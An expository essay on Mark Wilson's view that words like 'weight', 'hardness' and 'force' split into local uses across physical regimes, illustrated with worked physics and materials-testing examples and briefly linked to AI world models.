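# How words like "hardness", "force" and "red" split into local uses in new physical regimes, and what this means for world models

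## The idea that a word names one property everywhere

The American philosopher Mark Wilson has argued since the early 1980s that many descriptive words like "heavy", "hard" and "red" do not name the same feature everywhere they are used, although it is natural to assume that they do. As speakers apply these words to new materials, scales and conditions, their use splits into local uses. Each local use is reliable in its own setting, but different ones can pick out different features. "Weight" is a good first example because the physics is easy and undisputed.

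On the ground, the Earth pulls a 70-kilogram astronaut with a force of 70 × 9.81, or about 687 newtons. Aboard a station 400 kilometres up, she is 6,771 kilometres from the Earth's centre instead of 6,371. Gravity weakens with the square of that distance, so the pull drops to 687 × (6371/6771)², or about 608 newtons. NASA's *What is Microgravity?* similarly gives the field about 250 miles up as 88.8 percent of its strength at the surface. Yet a bathroom scale strapped to her feet would read zero, because she, the scale and the station are all falling round the Earth at the same rate and nothing presses her against the scale.

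The astronaut's weight can defensibly be given as 70 kilograms, 608 newtons or zero, but each answer would be a blunder in at least one of the settings that call for another. Her doctor will write 70 kilograms, since medical records give weight in kilograms and never in newtons, as the textbook publisher OpenStax observes. A crewmate also needs the figure in kilograms to judge how hard to push to get her moving. Someone calculating her orbit needs the 608 newtons, because that force bends her path round the Earth, and a calculation using zero would have her leave in a straight line. Zero is the useful answer for someone deciding whether she needs a chair.

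| Where she is | Mass | Pull of gravity | Reading on a spring scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the Earth | 70 kg | 687 N | 687 N |
| Standing on the Moon | 70 kg | about 113 N | about 113 N |
| In orbit at 400 km | 70 kg | about 608 N | 0 |

Metrologists have tried to fix the meaning of "weight" by official declaration. In 1901 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body behind the metric system, declared that the kilogram is a unit of mass and that weight is a quantity of the nature of a force. It did so to end the ambiguity in popular usage, according to the US standards institute's page *Historical context of the SI*. But in 2011 the International Electrotechnical Commission noted in Electropedia's *weight* that people still use the word for mass, a practice it deprecates.

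The official definition also leaves open whether the astronaut weighs 608 newtons or zero. It defines weight as mass times the local acceleration of free fall, which depends on the frame of reference. Her weight is 608 newtons, less two or three for the Earth's rotation, when that acceleration is measured relative to the Earth, and zero when it is measured relative to the cabin, where a pen stays where she lets go of it.

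### Predicates, properties and patches

A *predicate* is a descriptive word or phrase that speakers apply to things, and a *property* is a feature that things have whatever anyone calls it (Wilson often writes "attribute"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) gives the example of two potatoes that share the property of weighing 300 grams. Grams are a unit of mass, but the predicate "weighs" can also refer to gravitational pull or to the force a body exerts on its support, which are two further properties.

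A *regime* is a range of physical conditions (scale, speed, temperature, pressure, material) in which one simplified description works. Standing still on the Earth's surface is one such regime. In it, doubling an object's mass also doubles the pull of gravity on it and the reading on the scale. The strength of gravity varies by only about half a percent from place to place, so a grocer can sell potatoes by the kilogram using a spring scale. People who learn the word "weighs" there have no reason to ask which of the three properties it names, and it isn't obvious that their training settles the question. On the Moon, an object's mass is the same as on Earth, but the pull and the reading are both smaller. In orbit, the mass is still the same and gravity still pulls on the object, but the scale reads zero.

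The philosopher Robert Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, a long study of Wilson's main book, thinks it much too crude to call "weight" simply ambiguous. The uses of "weight" share inferences, whereas a river bank and a savings bank share only the sound of the word. On any use of "weight", for instance, two identical crates together weigh twice as much as one. Other inferences hold only locally. If a crate is weightless in orbit, you can infer that it will stay where you leave it, but not that you can stop it with one finger when it drifts towards you, because a half-tonne crate is as hard to stop there as anywhere else.

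Wilson's own comparison is with an atlas whose maps show the same ground in different projections. The Mercator projection turns a constant compass bearing into a straight line, which is what a navigator wants, and pays for it by stretching lengths by a factor of one over the cosine of the latitude. At 60 degrees north everything is twice as long and twice as wide as it would be at the equator, so four times the area. The Hammer projection keeps relative areas right and bends the bearings. Goode's projection cuts the map open, and Brandom lists it as the one for comparing shapes. "It looks bigger on the page, so it is bigger" is a fair inference on the Hammer sheet and a bad one on the Mercator sheet, much as "weightless, so easy to stop" is a bad one in orbit. No flat sheet can keep both angles and areas true, and no single quantity can both stay the same everywhere and vanish in free fall.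 (Brandom's sheets for "weight" are mass, gravitational force and the work needed to move a thing relative to its local surroundings; the reading on a scale is a handier stand-in for the last.)

Wilson calls a sheet of this kind a *patch*: a local way of using a word, with its own domain, techniques and permitted inferences. De Benedetto (2021), in *Taming conceptual wanderings*, an attempt to put Wilson's ideas into a formal framework, breaks a patch down into five parts, and the astronaut's cabin supplies all of them:

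- a vocabulary ("weighs", "weightless", "floats");
- a domain, the part of the physical world to which the vocabulary applies, here whatever is falling along with the cabin;
- local tools of reasoning, such as the rule that a thing released at rest stays put;
- boundaries, which the crew cross the moment the engines fire;
- principles of translation, which regulate what users may carry over from one patch to another.

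For "weight" the main principle of translation is short enough to write down. A body of mass *m*, in a place where gravity alone would give it an acceleration *g*, and which is actually accelerating downwards at *a*, presses on the scale beneath it with a force

*N* = *m*(*g* − *a*).

On the ground *a* is zero and the scale reads *mg*, the whole pull of gravity. In orbit *a* equals *g*, so the scale reads zero although *mg* is still 608 newtons. The methods of measurement also change. A beam balance, which compares a body with standard masses, gives the same result on the Moon as on the Earth, but it doesn't work in orbit because neither pan goes down. The crew can instead find a body's mass by fixing it to a spring and timing the oscillation, which is slower for a greater mass.

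A *façade* is a set of linked patches that looks from outside like one uniform theory or concept. The links may be partial. As De Benedetto explains, Wilson's view is that the same predicate can refer to different properties in two patches of one façade, and that inferences that are good in one patch may not hold outside it.

Weight is an easy case, though, and we shouldn't generalize much from it. De Benedetto says there is no neutral standpoint above the maps in Wilson's atlas from which one could call any of them the truest. This holds for weight only in a weak sense. None of the three quantities is the real weight, but Newton's theory contains all three and the formula that connects them, so a physicist can drop the word and lose nothing. We need harder cases to tell whether every word that splits can be replaced this way.

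### The classical picture and its opposite

Wilson calls the view he opposes the *classical picture*. (Psychologists use "classical theory" for a different idea, that concepts have definitions.) According to Brandom, an appendix to Wilson's main book sets out the picture in 44 theses. Three commitments are central to it.

On this view, each predicate is attached to one property, an attachment Wilson calls "classical gluing". A speaker who understands the predicate grasps something that settles in advance how to apply the word correctly in every circumstance. She may be unable to work out the answer in a strange case, but her word already commits her to one. Wilson calls this "semantic finality". The predicate's content also stays fixed over time, so new information can change what she believes about weight without changing what "weight" is about.

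The picture implies that the question "what does the astronaut weigh?" had an answer before anyone went into orbit, and that space travel merely tested who had understood the word. If no single answer is right, the picture implies that the word had several meanings all along. Wilson denies that usage is settled so far in advance. Milkov (2010), in a review of *Wandering Significance*, quotes him as saying that "much of a language's potential usage is likely to be currently formless", since nobody has yet settled how to use it in places that speakers rarely visit.

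The idea that a word names one property everywhere is attractive, and parts of it sound like platitudes. Teachers say that a pupil who cannot follow the instruction "layer the plant" has not grasped the concept of propagation. Whiting (2006), in a review of *Wandering Significance*, explains that Wilson finds such remarks harmless in themselves but thinks they encourage the idea of a fixed standard for measuring everyone's understanding. More importantly, we call the balls "spherical" but not the bench, and the obvious explanation is that the balls have a property which the bench lacks and which the word names. Arguments also need stable meanings, since a conclusion does not follow if "weighs" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. Disagreements need them too, because two people who mean different properties by a word are talking past each other. Finally, the idea keeps whether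 a thing has a property independent of what we find it useful to say, which Whiting counts among the main reasons for wanting to keep the classical view.

Others had rejected the picture before Wilson, among them the American logician W. V. Quine and, in his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein. They explained a word's meaning by its role in something larger instead of by a link to one property. In the version Wilson mainly addresses, "weight" gets its meaning from its place in a whole theory, through its inferential ties to words like "mass", "force" and "fall", so when the theory changes, the meaning of every word in it shifts a little. Wilson calls this "hazy holism". He accepts much of what motivated its defenders, but he thinks they chose far too large a unit. In the case of the drifting crate, a single inference fails, from "weightless" to "easy to stop", and it fails at an identifiable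 boundary. Saying that meaning depends on the whole theory doesn't help us find that boundary. Whiting reports the further objection that holism is still basically classical, because it attaches a determinate content to the entire language, as the older view did to each word.

Wilson traces the habit to what he calls the "Theory T syndrome", the practice of starting a discussion with "Let T and T′ be two theories" and never examining what either contains. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall that this habit led Quine to treat as rigid the parts of scientific reasoning that commonly adapt. (Brandom, who himself explains meaning through inference, thinks that Wilson lumps too many views together under this heading.) Wilson still talks of properties. According to De Benedetto, he holds that some predicates largely fit the classical picture, that others do not, and that one predicate may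 fit it at some times and not at others.

### Wilson's work

Wilson wrote his thesis under the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who suggested to him that the history of science is a good place to study how descriptive vocabularies evolve. His puzzlement began earlier, in his first college physics course. He told Marshall that the class moved from Newton's three laws to beads sliding along wires, and he could not see how the new material followed from the old. He has been thinking about the question ever since, mostly as a professor of philosophy. His University of Pittsburgh staff page, *Mark Wilson*, lists publications going back to "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), a paper with a thought experiment in which what a word applies to depends on the order in which its speakers meet new things.

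*Wandering Significance* (2006) extended the argument to dozens of cases, most of them from engineering and applied mathematics. *Physics Avoidance* (2017) collects nine essays on how scientists avoid calculations that are too hard to carry out, chiefly by describing a complicated system with few quantities. In a review of *Physics Avoidance*, Ryckman (2018) reads the earlier book as an attack on the classical theory of the concept, and the later one as building on it to criticise Theory T thinking in the philosophy of science and metaphysics. In *Imitation of Rigor*, Wilson turned to the history of philosophy. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that philosophers took the ideal of a single theory derived from axioms from physicists such as Heinrich Hertz, although mechanics itself progressed by working out where each of several notions of force applies and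 how to move from one to the next.

The same issue arises for AI systems that have a *world model*, a learned representation of how the world works that the system uses to make predictions and answer questions. Such a system learns words like "weight", "hard" and "force" mostly from situations where their use is settled. People may then ask it for the probability that a statement containing one of these words is true in a situation where the word's use is unsettled.

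## Hardness: one word for several kinds of resistance

Children learn the word "hard" by touch. A table resists a push and a cushion gives way, and they then extend the word to stones, ice and stale bread. The philosophers of science Novick and Haueis (2023) report in *Patchworks and operations* that, on Wilson's account of this everyday use, a material counts as harder the more strongly it produces a feeling of resistance. But touch can't distinguish between very hard materials, because steel, glass and diamond all feel equally unyielding.

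To rank them you have to do something more drastic. Brandom's options are to press a weight on the sample, squeeze it, strike it, scratch it, cut it or rub it. Engineers have turned most of these into standard tests, and the results don't always agree. All six methods rank a pebble as harder than a pillow, which makes it easy to suppose that they detect one property.

### Scratching

The oldest test of hardness, which needs no instrument, is whether one body can scratch another. The French naturalist Réaumur used it before the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs did, according to the engineering encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur. In 1812 Mohs picked ten minerals, each of which scratches those below it, and numbered them from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. Geologists use the scale mainly to identify minerals, and for that an order is enough. The numbers don't measure how much harder one mineral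 is than another. A laboratory guide, Missouri S&T's *Introduction to Hardness Testing*, warns that the scale is not linear. Corundum, at 9, is only one step below diamond, but diamond resists denting at least four times as well.

A point scratches a surface by pushing material aside or, in a brittle solid, by chipping it out. It has to sink in first, so Brazhkin and Solozhenko (2018), in *Myths about new ultrahard phases*, treat scratching as denting on a tiny scale. They note that a particle three to five times softer than diamond can leave a permanent mark on a flat diamond surface. Two bodies may therefore each be able to scratch the other, depending on which has the sharp corner and which the flat face. The old criterion then makes each body harder than the other.

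### Denting

Manufacturers wanted a number. In 1900 Johan Brinell, the technical manager of a Swedish ironworks, pressed a hardened steel ball into a flat metal surface, took the ball away and measured the dent. The Brinell hardness is the load *W* divided by the curved area of the dent. For a ball of diameter *D* and a dent of diameter *d*, this is

HB = 2*W* / (π*D*² [1 − √(1 − (*d*/*D*)²)]).

Testers traditionally give the load in kilograms-force. One kilogram-force is the Earth's pull on a one-kilogram mass. With the usual 10-millimetre ball and a load of 3,000 kilograms-force, a dent 4 millimetres across gives a hardness of 229. A dent of that size averages over many grains of the metal, so the test suits castings and other coarse or uneven materials.

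The Vickers test, which dates from 1922, uses a diamond pyramid whose opposite faces meet at 136 degrees. It leaves a square dent. If the diagonal of the square is *d*, its area seen from above is *d*²/2, and the sloping faces have a larger area by a factor of 1/sin 68°. Dividing the load *F* by the area of the faces gives

HV = 2*F* sin 68° / *d*² = 1.854 *F*/*d*²,

with *F* in kilograms-force and *d* in millimetres. The operating guide MIT DMSE Breakerspace's *Innovatest Nemesis 5100G2 Hardness Tester* uses the example of a polished piece of steel that reads 669.4 under a load of one kilogram-force. Working backwards, the diagonal must be √(1.854/669.4), or 0.0526 millimetres, about the width of a fine hair. The dent is about a seventh as deep as it is wide. In units of pressure the steel's hardness is 6.56 gigapascals (GPa), or some 65,000 atmospheres. The test works on almost anything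 that keeps a dent, from soft metals to ceramics.

Rockwell's test needs no microscope, and less skilled staff can run it quickly. The machine presses a diamond cone or a ball lightly into the metal to set a zero, applies the full load, returns to the light load and measures how much deeper the cone or ball now sits. On the C scale, which is for heat-treated steel, the reading is 100 minus one point for every two micrometres of extra depth, so a reading of 62 means 76 micrometres.

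For half a century nobody agreed on which property the dents measured. In 1925 an engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards called hardness "a hazily conceived conglomeration or aggregate of properties". Hutchings's *The contributions of David Tabor to the science of indentation hardness* describes a 1942 handbook covering tests based on penetration, scratching, rebound, machinability, magnetism and electrical properties. In 1943 Scientific American's *What is Hardness?* complained that people were defining hardness by the methods of their testers, "rather than vice versa".

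In 1948 the physicist David Tabor explained how a metal's hardness relates to its *yield stress*, the stress at which a free-standing bar of the metal begins to deform permanently. Metal under an indenter can withstand a pressure higher than the yield stress because the surrounding metal confines it. Theorists had put the ratio of that pressure to the yield stress at about 3, and Tabor found that 2.8 fitted the data for copper and mild steel. The steel in the MIT example should therefore have a yield stress of a little over 2 GPa. His theory also explained why steelmakers had been able to estimate a steel's tensile strength from a dent. For metals, then, "hardness" came to have a fairly definite meaning, resistance to plastic flow (permanent deformation without breaking).

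Even so, the number depends partly on the test. Most metals get stronger as they deform, so the indenter hardens the metal it is testing. Tabor found that a Vickers reading reflects the metal's strength after a strain of about 8 percent. With a ball, the strain grows with the load. The load *W* and the width *d* of the dent obey *W* = *kd*ⁿ (Meyer's law), where *n* runs from 2 for metal fully hardened by earlier working to about 2.5 for annealed (heat-softened) metal. The average pressure under the ball is then proportional to *d*ⁿ⁻². Doubling the width of the dent therefore raises the measured hardness of the annealed metal by about 41 percent, but does not change that of the fully hardened metal.

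### Squeezing, bouncing and wearing away

Brinell's rule fails for rubber. A ball pressed into an eraser leaves no dent once it is removed, so the load divided by the area of the dent is infinite, and the eraser counts as harder than any steel. Brazhkin and Solozhenko mention soft rubber as a warning to people who measure dents after removing the load.

Rubber makers measure hardness with a Shore durometer, which takes its reading while a small point is still pressed into the sample. A calibrated spring pushes the point in, and a dial reads 100 if it doesn't sink in and 0 if it goes in fully. The A version has a blunt point and a light spring for rubber, while the D version has a sharper point and a stronger spring for stiff plastics. The sample's response is mainly elastic, meaning it springs back. Novick and Haueis identify the property behind the reading as *Young's modulus*, the stress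 needed per unit of fractional stretching or squeezing, which is a measure of stiffness. On another scale for rubber, the International Rubber Hardness Degree, 0 explicitly corresponds to a modulus of zero and 100 to an infinite one.

Albert Shore's other instrument, the scleroscope, drops a diamond-tipped weight on a polished surface, and the tester notes how high it bounces. Denting steel takes energy from the bounce, so the weight rebounds higher from a harder steel, which dents less. But a resilient rubber can also return much of the energy, because it springs back. The rebound scale can therefore compare one steel with another, but Missouri S&T cautions that between a steel and a rubber it may have little or no correlation with other measures of hardness.

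People who lay floors care less about a single dent than about years of wear from gritty shoes. According to AccessScience, abrasion tests indicate how stone and paving will perform. In the dry sand test, a turning wheel rubs sand against the sample, and the tester calculates how much material the sample has lost. This gives a rate of wear, which depends on both plastic flow and how easily chips break off. A material may resist one well but not the other.

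### Where the tests agree and where they part

Nylon is soft enough to test with a durometer and firm enough to keep a dent from a Brinell or Rockwell indenter. Novick and Haueis note that testers can calibrate the two kinds of instrument to give consistent values on nylon, and that with both, more force produces more deformation. Someone who works from rubber through nylon to steel will therefore find no break in the use of "hard", even though the word tracks stiffness in rubber and yield stress in steel.

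The tests' results agree less consistently for knives. In Novick and Haueis's example, an indentation test and an abrasion test give the same value for a knife of carbide chrome but different values for one of tool steel. The example is schematic. One test measures a pressure and the other a rate of loss, so comparing their values requires a common scale. But metallurgists are familiar with this kind of disagreement. Two tool steels with the same Rockwell number can wear at very different rates if one contains more grains of hard carbide, which obstruct the abrasive sand.

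Lead and nylon show that the order of two materials can reverse completely. These are typical handbook values:

| Material | Young's modulus | Yield stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | about 16 GPa | about 0.01 GPa |
| Nylon, dry | about 3 GPa | about 0.07 GPa |

If you squeeze equal blocks of the two so gently that both spring back, the nylon gives about five times as much as the lead. If you squeeze them harder, the lead is the first to deform for good, at about a seventh of the stress that nylon can take. So lead is harder by the property that rubber makers care about, and nylon is harder by the property that steelmakers care about. (A durometer is too crude to show the reversal, because its sharper version leaves permanent dents in lead.)

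A change of conditions can also reverse which of two materials is harder in the same test. At room temperature diamond has an indentation hardness of 80 to 120 GPa, far above that of silicon carbide, a common abrasive. Brazhkin and Solozhenko report that at 1,400 kelvin the Vickers hardness of a diamond crystal falls to between 15 and 20 GPa, while that of silicon carbide is about 25 GPa. Diamond flows much more easily when it is hot.

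Workshops convert between hardness scales using tables. The compilers test many samples from one family of metals by two methods and list the matching values, so that a steel with a Vickers hardness of 669 comes out at about 59 on the Rockwell C scale. The American standard, ASTM E140, covers a limited number of metal families and advises converting only when a direct test is impossible. Plastics-testing specialists at Polymer Service Merseburg report that the tables work well for ordinary steel and cast steel but are significantly off for cold-worked and high-alloy steels. For plastics, they know of no conversions except the one between Shore A and Shore D, since nobody has studied the matter systematically.

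These tables are a much weaker link than the formula for "weight", which holds for bodies of any material. A hardness table records that two responses happen to rise and fall together within a family of similar materials, and it gives no guidance about materials outside that family.

Brandom points out another difference from weight. The patches of "hardness" join at their edges, because striking gradually becomes a worse test and scratching a better one as materials get more brittle. Where patches overlap, the verdict on a sample with intermediate properties can depend on which materials the assessor started with. Someone who started with brittle materials will bring scratch tests and their standards, while someone who started with malleable ones will bring compression tests and may rank the same sample differently. Brandom concludes that there may be no straightforward fact about which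 of two samples is harder.

### Shallow dents

Makers of microchips and protective coatings need to know the hardness of layers much thinner than the depth of a Brinell dent. They use nanoindenters, machines that press in a tiny diamond tip and record load and depth continuously, because the dent is too small to measure with an ordinary microscope. A pyramid-shaped tip makes a dent of the same shape at every depth, so conventional plasticity theory predicts the same hardness at every depth. This is about right for large dents, so MIT DMSE Breakerspace tells its students that Vickers values taken at different loads are equivalent. But below about 100 grams-force, the measured hardness usually rises as the dent gets smaller.

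William Nix and Huajian Gao proposed a formula for this rise in 1998:

*H* = *H*₀ √(1 + *h*\*/*h*).

Here *h* is the depth of the dent, *H*₀ is the hardness that a very deep dent would give, and *h*\* is a length, typically around a micrometre, that depends on the material and the angle of the tip. Metal flows through the movement of *dislocations*, which are line-shaped faults in the crystal. To fit round the pyramid, the metal must acquire extra dislocations. Their total length grows as *h*², but the volume they occupy grows as *h*³, so their density falls as 1/*h*. Dislocations obstruct each other, and the strength of a metal rises as the square root of their total density. Adding the extra dislocations to those already present gives the formula.

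Suppose that *h*\* is 1 micrometre. Compared with its hardness in a very deep dent, the metal is 1.05 times as hard at a depth of 10 micrometres, 1.41 times as hard at 1 micrometre, and 3.3 times as hard at 0.1 micrometres. Below about 0.1 micrometres, the measured hardness is lower than the formula predicts, partly because real tips are slightly round and partly because the dislocations spread beyond the region that Nix and Gao assumed.

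A deep dent in a coating partly measures the material underneath. The usual rule of thumb is to go no deeper than a tenth of the coating's thickness. For a coating one micrometre thick, that means at most 0.1 micrometres, where the size effect is large, so the tester can avoid the influence of the substrate or of size, but not both. *Hardness and Related Properties* (1972), a symposium paper on paints and varnishes, concluded that hardness is not an intrinsic property of such finishes, because the reading depends on the film's thickness and on what is under it.

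These readings are as valid as the deep value. An engineer designing an axle needs *H*₀, while one designing a microscopic switch needs the hardness at the depth to which its contacts will press into each other.

### Harder than diamond

Matar (2009), in *Ultra-hard materials*, observes that the statement "diamond is the hardest material" raises the questions of whether hardness has a definition and whether the statement is true. Both questions became pressing in the 1990s, when researchers began to report carbon materials much harder than diamond. They made these materials by squeezing and heating fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms, and some of the reported hardnesses reached 300 GPa.

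Brazhkin and Solozhenko reject these reports, partly because of the indenter. The theory of indentation tests assumes a rigid indenter, at least several times harder and stiffer than the sample, and none exists for a sample that rivals diamond. The diamond point itself deforms, and the measured hardness can be several times higher than an ideally rigid point would give. Nanoindenters don't solve the problem, because the tip usually breaks before the sample yields. Brazhkin and Solozhenko argue that indentation tests in this range can only roughly compare two bodies.

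The rest of their case depends on elastic moduli, which physicists can calculate from first principles to within a percent or two. A material resists compression mainly because its bonding electrons are densely packed, and diamond has the densest packing known. Diamond's bulk modulus, which measures resistance to uniform compression, is 445 GPa. One group had reported a bulk modulus of 1,700 GPa for a fullerene-based carbon 10 to 20 percent less dense than diamond. The same group's data gave that material a shear modulus (its resistance to a change of shape) two or three times lower than diamond's. Hardness follows the shear modulus fairly closely, so the material should have been much softer than diamond.

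They do accept smaller gains. Diamond made of grains 10 to 20 nanometres across is harder than a single crystal, because the boundaries between grains block dislocations. On the Knoop test, which is similar to the Vickers test but uses an elongated pyramid, it measures 130 to 140 GPa, 10 to 40 percent above single-crystal diamond. The hardest known material may well be this fine-grained diamond, which is "harder than diamond" only if "diamond" means a single crystal rather than the substance.

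Which quantity people compare also matters. Most of the figures below come from Brazhkin and Solozhenko. The last is calculated with their formula for a cone of tip angle 2φ pressed into a purely elastic material, *P* = *E* cot φ/(2 − 2ν²), using a Young's modulus *E* of 1,140 GPa and a Poisson's ratio ν (sideways bulge relative to squeeze) of 0.07.

| What "hardness" stands for | Value for diamond |
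|---|---|
| Indentation hardness at room temperature | 80–120 GPa |
| Vickers hardness at 1,400 K | 15–20 GPa |
| Calculated shear strength of a flawless crystal | 95–115 GPa |
| Elastic pressure under a rigid 136° cone | about 230 GPa |

A material could surpass diamond in one of these kinds of resistance and fall short in another. This possibility matters for hexagonal diamond, or lonsdaleite, whose carbon atoms form a hexagonal lattice instead of a cubic one. Some simulations predict that it is more than 50 percent harder than ordinary diamond, as Reddick (2026) reports in *‘Transformational!’: Experts just created a ‘harder than diamond’ material in landmark breakthrough*. Theorists usually compute an ideal hardness, the strength of a perfect lattice under an indenter, because dents in real crystals depend too much on the crystals' flaws. Such a prediction could be correct even if real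 lonsdaleite crystals cut granite no better than ordinary diamond does.

*Nitrogen-vacancy centre in lonsdaleite* (2025) attributes lonsdaleite's predicted hardness to shorter bonds, and says that the lack of large samples has made it difficult to confirm. It was also unclear whether lonsdaleite existed as a distinct material. Németh and colleagues claimed in 2014 that it was ordinary diamond with stacking faults, and *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology* (2025) cites this claim without endorsing or disputing it. Chinese teams have now made sizable amounts, in one experiment by holding graphite at about 200,000 atmospheres and 1,900°C. These samples allow direct tests, but a Vickers reading of 150 GPa on them would still come from a diamond point that deforms along with the sample.

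A Chinese weapons laboratory says it has observed another form of carbon, BC8, for the first time. *Superdiamond observed for the first time, say Chinese researchers* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes BC8 as thought to be both denser and harder than diamond. Brazhkin and Solozhenko would grant that a denser form of carbon might be slightly less compressible, but they hold that diamond has the highest shear modulus and hardness even among hypothetical carbons, including denser ones.

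They also consider hardness almost useless for predicting how a tool will perform, since toughness, wear resistance and stability under heat matter much more. In their view, the contest continues because "hard" and "soft" are everyday words, unlike "fracture toughness", so "harder than diamond" looks attractive in an article or a grant proposal.

### Is hardness simply resistance to deformation?

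Wilson concludes that "hardness" does not name a single property. As people needed a more precise notion than the everyday one, they came to use the word for different properties in different materials, for reasons of convenience as well as physics. Steelmakers adopted Brinell's test because it is quick and does not ruin the product. The test also works on many plastics, but plastics manufacturers rarely use it because they make their products differently and other tests suit them better. According to Novick and Haueis, having a workable notion of hardness for metals did not determine how the word would apply to plastics, and people had to work that out over time.

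Defining hardness as resistance to deformation partly unifies the tests. It explains why a durometer reading counts as a measure of hardness and a melting point doesn't, and why every test ranks the pebble above the pillow. But deformation can be temporary or permanent, and lead resists the temporary kind better than nylon does and the permanent kind worse, so the definition doesn't tell us which of them is harder. It also doesn't comfortably cover abrasion tests, which measure how much material has been removed rather than how far it has moved.

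Choosing one kind of deformation could repair the proposal, but it would exclude an established use of "hardness". If hardness is stiffness, blacksmiths don't harden steel by heating and quenching it. That treatment can raise a tool steel's Vickers hardness from about 200 to over 700, but its Young's modulus stays close to 200 GPa. If hardness is instead resistance to permanent deformation, blacksmiths do harden steel, but the rubber industry has been measuring something else for a century, because a good rubber springs back from any dent that doesn't tear it.

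Standards writers have tried to combine resistance to temporary and permanent deformation in one number. In the test now called Martens hardness, the machine divides the load by the area of contact while the indenter is still pressed in, so both kinds of deformation count and even an eraser gets a finite value. A 2000 draft of the international standard called the result "universal hardness", but the committee dropped the name because it could cause confusion. Martens hardness is well defined and is probably the best candidate for a general measure of resistance to deformation. But a springy material and a permanently yielding one can get the same number, and the test doesn't measure resistance to wear.

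A defender of the single property could weaken the claim further and say that hardness is a profile of resistances, with one body harder than another only if it does better on all of them. This keeps most everyday comparisons true, such as that steel is harder than butter. But the defender would then be conceding Wilson's main point, because a profile doesn't put all materials in one order. Lead and nylon would have no ranking, although a plumber choosing a washer and an engineer choosing a bearing can each rank them easily once they know the part's load and whether it has to spring back.

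## Force: from particles to rigid bodies and fluids

"Force" is among Wilson's main examples of a word that picks out different properties in different places, although it seems more likely than "hardness" to name a single property. It has one unit, the newton, and one law, *F* = *ma*, which physicists apply to planets, bridges and air alike. But classical mechanics, to which the word belongs, isn't one theory, and this is part of Wilson's reason. His *Determinism and the Mystery of the Missing Physics* (2007) surveys several distinct foundations for it, and a blog post about that paper, *Wilson on the Missing Physics* (2009), lists three: point masses, rigid bodies with perfect constraints, and continuous matter.

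### Forces between points

A point mass has a mass and a position but no size. In the simplest version of mechanics, forces act between pairs of such points, along the line that joins them, and the two members of a pair push or pull each other equally hard. For gravity the size of the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *r* is the distance between the points and *G* is a constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units. The Earth and the Moon, 384,000 kilometres apart, pull on each other with about 2.0 × 10²⁰ newtons. Dividing by the Moon's mass gives its acceleration, 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Earth is 81 times as massive and accelerates 81 times less. With more bodies, you add up all the pulls on each one, find the accelerations, move everything forward a moment and start again.

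In this procedure, the positions determine the forces, and the forces determine the accelerations. You can therefore calculate a force before you know how the body will move.

*F* = *ma* gives a body's acceleration only once the forces on it have been specified. According to a column in Physics Today, the equation acquires meaning through additional assumptions about *F*. Some of these follow from modern physics under suitable conditions, while others, such as the "laws" of friction and elasticity, are rough generalizations from experience. Wilson (1989), in *Critical Notice*, a long review of John Earman's book on determinism, argues that the list of assumptions can't be short. Classical forces start to be good approximations at about the scale of molecules, where there are a great many kinds of force, and it may take quantum mechanics to classify them.

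### A bead on a wire

The next topic in a physics course is often a bead sliding along a wire, the topic that baffled Wilson as a student. Suppose that a bead of mass *m* slides without friction on an upright circular hoop of radius *R*, starting from rest level with the hoop's centre. By the time it reaches the bottom it has fallen a height *R*, so ½*mv*² = *mgR* and *v*² = 2*gR*. Anything moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*, which here is 2*g*. The wire pushes the bead up with a force *N* and gravity pulls it down with *mg*, so

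*N* − *mg* = *m* × 2*g*, and therefore *N* = 3*mg*.

For a 10-gram bead, that is 0.29 newtons. If the bead had started from the top of the hoop, *v*² would be 4*gR* and the force would be 5*mg*. If it were sitting at the bottom, the force would be *mg*. The same wire can therefore exert different forces on the same bead at the same place.

We assumed that the bead would stay on the hoop, calculated its acceleration from its speed and the hoop's shape, and then used *F* = *ma* to find the force. This required no law about wires. With a perfect constraint, we calculate the force from the motion, which is the reverse of what we do with gravity.

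The bead stays on the wire, which justifies the calculated force but doesn't explain how the wire comes to push with 0.29 newtons on one occasion and 0.49 on another. Real wires do this by bending. If this one acts as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the bead displaces it by about 3 micrometres in the first case and 5 in the second, so the force depends on position after all. A stiffer wire exerts the same force with a smaller displacement. In a perfectly rigid wire the displacement is zero and the stiffness infinite, so the spring law no longer gives a particular force, and we can only work it out from the fact that the bead stays on the wire.

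The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange found a way to leave *N* out altogether. If θ is the bead's angle from the bottom of the hoop, its motion obeys

*mR*² d²θ/d*t*² = −*mgR* sin θ.

The right-hand side acts as a force in the equation, and physicists call it a generalized force, but its unit is the newton-metre. In *Hertz's Mechanics and a Unitary Notion of Force*, Eisenthal (2021) points out that Lagrangian forces need not have the dimensions of force and can have as many components as the system has independent ways to move. They are still linked to energy, because a generalized force times a small change in its coordinate is always an amount of work.

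Perfect constraints also have limits. The philosopher John Norton described a smooth, rigid dome on which a point mass, at a distance *r* from the top, accelerates away from it at √*r* (in suitable units). The mass can stay at the top forever, because its acceleration there is zero. But *r* = *t*⁴/144 satisfies the same equation, so the mass can also start sliding at any moment, with nothing to set it off. Norton concluded that classical mechanics is not deterministic. According to *Wilson on the Missing Physics*, Wilson replies that Norton used only one fragment of mechanics and misread a "descriptive hole" in it. This seems right at least for real domes, because Norton's surface has infinite curvature at its highest point and nobody could build that out of atoms.

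### Rigid bodies

A billiard ball contains some 10²⁵ atoms, and specifying their positions would take three numbers for each atom. If the ball keeps its shape, six numbers are enough: three for the position of its centre and three angles for its orientation. Brandom quotes Wilson's description of the rigid body as a scheme for reducing variables that uses what we already know about an object's large-scale behaviour to simplify our reasoning about the rest.

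Treating a body as rigid permits some inferences that fail elsewhere. Sliding a force along its line of action doesn't change how a rigid body moves, so pushing a railway carriage from behind has the same effect on its motion as pulling it equally hard from the front. An engineer designing the carriage's frame can't treat the two as equivalent, because the push compresses the frame and the pull stretches it.

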